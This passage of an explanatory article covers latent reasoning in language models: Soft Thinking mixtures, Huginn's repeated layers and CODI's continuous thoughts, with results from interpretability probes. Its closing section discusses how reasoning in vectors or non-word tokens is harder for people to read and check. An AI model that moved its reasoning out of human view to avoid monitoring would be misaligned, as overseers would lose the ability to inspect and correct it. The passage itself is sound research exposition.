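$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

In practice, the program keeps only the most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.

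After "the cat", the toy model's two most likely tokens are "sat" and "the". Their rescaled probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent, so the next input is

$$0.88\,(-1,-1) + 0.12\,(1,0) = (-0.76, -0.88).$$

With this vector in the third position, the model gives "cat" a probability of 64 per cent. With "sat" there, the probability would be 77 per cent, and with "the" it would be 2 per cent. The average of these last two, weighted by 88 and 12 per cent, is 68 per cent, so the mixture roughly reproduces the average of both continuations in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues justify the method by this approximation, but it may get worse over thousands of steps.

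The tests of Soft Thinking used three open models with 32 or 70 billion weights. For QwQ-32B, the average score on four sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 83.8 to 86.3, and the reasoning behind correct answers became 12 per cent shorter. The largest gain was on the AIME 2024 competition, from 76.9 to 83.3, but that set has only 30 problems. The average gain was 1.6 points compared with always choosing the most likely token.

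Mixtures can also make a model repeat itself or become incoherent. To prevent this, Soft Thinking ends the reasoning when the model has given its top next token a very high probability for several steps in a row. This may partly explain why the reasoning is shorter. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) suggests that mixtures work without training because they always lie between token embeddings. In the toy model, mixtures lie inside the triangle formed by the three embeddings, whereas Coconut's vector (1, 2) lies outside it. Even so, the paper reports that reasoning can degrade when the mixtures are too different from the inputs the model was trained on.

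The models may not follow several paths at once. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) examined several models during Soft Thinking and found that they rely mainly on the most probable token in the mixture. This agrees with the experiment on mixed country names, where the middle layers mostly settled on one of the two. Soft Thinking would then be close to always choosing the most likely token, which fits the small difference between the two methods in QwQ-32B. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* proposes adding randomness to the mixtures and reports better results on eight sets of problems.

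### Repeating layers before each token

Depth-recurrent models do more computation by running a block of layers several times before they emit a token, so their depth isn't fixed. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, studied Huginn-3.5B, which has two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers. In the first round, the repeated block receives random numbers and the output of the opening layers. In each later round, it receives its own previous result and that same output. With 16 rounds, a vector passes through 68 layers.

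If Huginn reasoned in steps, the intermediate result of a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1, which is 6, should become readable before the final result, 7. Lu and colleagues tracked both results in 67 simple problems that the model had solved. Both rose quickly in the lens's ranking during the first few rounds, and the final result generally ranked higher. Around the sixth round the two often swapped ranks, which could mean that the model was revising its answer, but the researchers leave this open.

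The readings also depended heavily on the lens. At the last of the four repeated layers, the logit lens returned words such as "friendships", while a lens that used Huginn's own closing layers returned numbers from the same hidden state. At the first repeated layer, the logit lens returned the numbers instead. The lack of clear steps in these readings is therefore weak evidence that Huginn takes none, and Lu and colleagues don't rule them out.

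Huginn answered 3.1 per cent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems correctly with 4 rounds and 4.9 per cent with 32. Its score didn't improve further with up to 256 rounds. When it could write out its steps, it scored 24.9 per cent, or 38.1 per cent with more lenient marking, so more rounds didn't replace written steps in this model.

### Steps inside continuous thoughts

The best evidence that vectors can carry real reasoning steps comes from *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026), which studies CODI. CODI trains one model both as a teacher that writes out its reasoning and as a student that uses a fixed number of continuous thoughts instead. Training makes the student's hidden states just before the answer resemble the teacher's.

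Liang and Pan trained a three-layer transformer on a calculation with known intermediate results. It starts with $s_1 = x_1$, and each new input $x_t$ changes the result according to

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16 after subtracting 50.

With three inputs, the intermediate result was readable at all six continuous thoughts. The model also used it. When the researchers changed the second input, the answers became wrong, but restoring the original hidden state at the first thought corrected about 80 per cent of them. Restoring it at the second thought, in the earlier layers, corrected about 70 per cent. Restoring later thoughts had no effect, although the result was readable there too. The model copied the last input directly to the position of the answer, without passing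 it through the thoughts. With four inputs, the model formed both intermediate results.

This orderly process broke down in longer calculations. With five or more inputs, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. Varying the number of continuous thoughts from 1 to 20 didn't lengthen the chain.

Liang and Pan explain the shortcut by how much information each step discards. Multiplying by 10 and adding 1 modulo 50 can give only five results (1, 11, 21, 31 and 41), so most of what happened earlier no longer matters. A model can then do well by keeping a rough summary and the last few steps. Modulo 41, no step discards information, because 41 is prime, and the answer depends on every input. In that case, the model's accuracy fell sharply and its intermediate results were no longer readable. The researchers found the same pattern in another task, where they could directly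 control how much each step discards.

These results show that continuous thoughts can hold real steps, at least in a tiny model doing short calculations. But a correct answer isn't enough to prove that they do, since the same model solved many longer problems without going through every step.

### What vectors gain and text keeps

A continuous thought can pass on thousands of numbers, including information about how close the alternatives were, while a token passes on about 17 bits. But people can read text, correct it and give it to another model. Experiments on mixtures and written reasoning show that both advantages have limits. Brauer and colleagues used another language model to interpret logit lens readings, and recovered 82 to 94 per cent of the intermediate results behind filler tokens. These results were numbers and names, which are easier to read than a plan or an intention. Tokens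 aren't always readable either, and in *Thinking Without Words* (2026) models reason in newly added tokens that aren't words in any language. Baherwani and colleagues expect AI companies to try to move reasoning out of the text because long answers are expensive to write.
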